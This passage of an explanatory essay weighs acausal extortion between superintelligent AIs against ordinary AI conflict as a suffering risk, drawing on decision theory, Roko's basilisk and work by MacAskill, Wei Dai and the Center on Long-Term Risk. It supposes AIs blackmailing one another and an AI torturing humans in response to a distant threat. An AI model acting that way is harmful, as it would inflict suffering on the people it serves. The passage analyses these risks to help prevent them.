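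The threat might still fail. The target might have a policy of refusing threats or of not investigating them, and the threatener would have to predict the target's response from just as far away. Commitment races make it hard to be sure that every superintelligence would find a safe policy in time. But if Critch's argument about shared norms is right, habitual extortionists might lose more than they gained. Nobody has proved which effect would be stronger.

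An AI that followed causal decision theory would ignore the threat, because nothing it did could affect the distant AI. But people can't rely on future AIs to follow that theory. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist who is uncertain between the theories should act on evidential decision theory, even if she thinks causal decision theory is considerably more likely to be right. Her choice might be evidence about what very many similar agents will do, so far more could depend on it if the evidential theory is correct. An AI that accepted this argument might respond to distant threats even if it doubted that its response mattered.

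These threats also differ from Roko's in that they target a superintelligence, and humans are at most hostages. A person does not become a target by reading about the danger, and her private beliefs would not persuade a distant AI to spare or punish her. The danger depends on how people design the AI that might receive the threat.

In an online discussion of s-risks, one participant called harmful acausal dynamics the most important s-risk. They suggested that an AI elsewhere in the multiverse might blackmail ours into torturing everyone, or that ours might fail to make a trade that would have prevented the blackmail. One person replied that this sounded "lunatic". A more useful reply came from someone who has thought a good deal about acausal cooperation and considers it extremely important, but could hardly see how it should affect work on s-risks. That person preferred to study ordinary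 conflict, which has happened countless times and requires speculation only about how it would apply to AI.

The second reply is more persuasive because it rests on a difference in evidence. Conflict between AIs in contact requires only that they have incompatible aims and can hurt each other. An acausal threat requires a distant AI with the right motives, sufficiently accurate predictions on both sides, and a target whose decision theory tells it to respond. If these requirements made acausal threats 1,000 times less likely to cause a disaster here, they would be the greater danger only if more than 1,000 times as much suffering depended on them. But the suffering an AI could cause is about the same whether it tortures people because of a distant threat or a nearby one, since it has the same matter and energy available.

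Suffering in other universes may count too, but someone who argues from it could enlarge the stakes by assuming more universes, without offering any evidence that acausal threats succeed in them. The argument would then begin to look Pascalian. It would also be just as hard to say which action reduced the danger. An AI that understood distant minds better might make good bargains with them, but it might also become easier to threaten.

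Researchers can do some useful work without first deciding which danger is greater. Wei Dai proposes preserving and improving civilisation's ability to do philosophy, and building AIs that can help correct their users' philosophical errors instead of simply deferring to them. That would be valuable even if no distant AI existed. The Center on Long-Term Risk has worked on an "overseer's manual" for avoiding serious mistakes in acausal trade, and thinks safe Pareto improvements could help with both acausal threats and ordinary conflict.

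The person who preferred to study ordinary conflict was more optimistic, arguing that if someone discovered how AIs could cooperate, every AI would adopt the solution out of self-interest. DiGiovanni's examples suggest that this might not happen, because an AI can commit itself too early or lose the ability to change its goals.

Wei Dai suggested directing people to these problems only if they were likely to help solve them. Raemon answered that contributing is unlikely to be a useful short-term goal for someone already distressed about acausal extortion, and compared the urge to keep working on it to wanting to text an ex at two in the morning.
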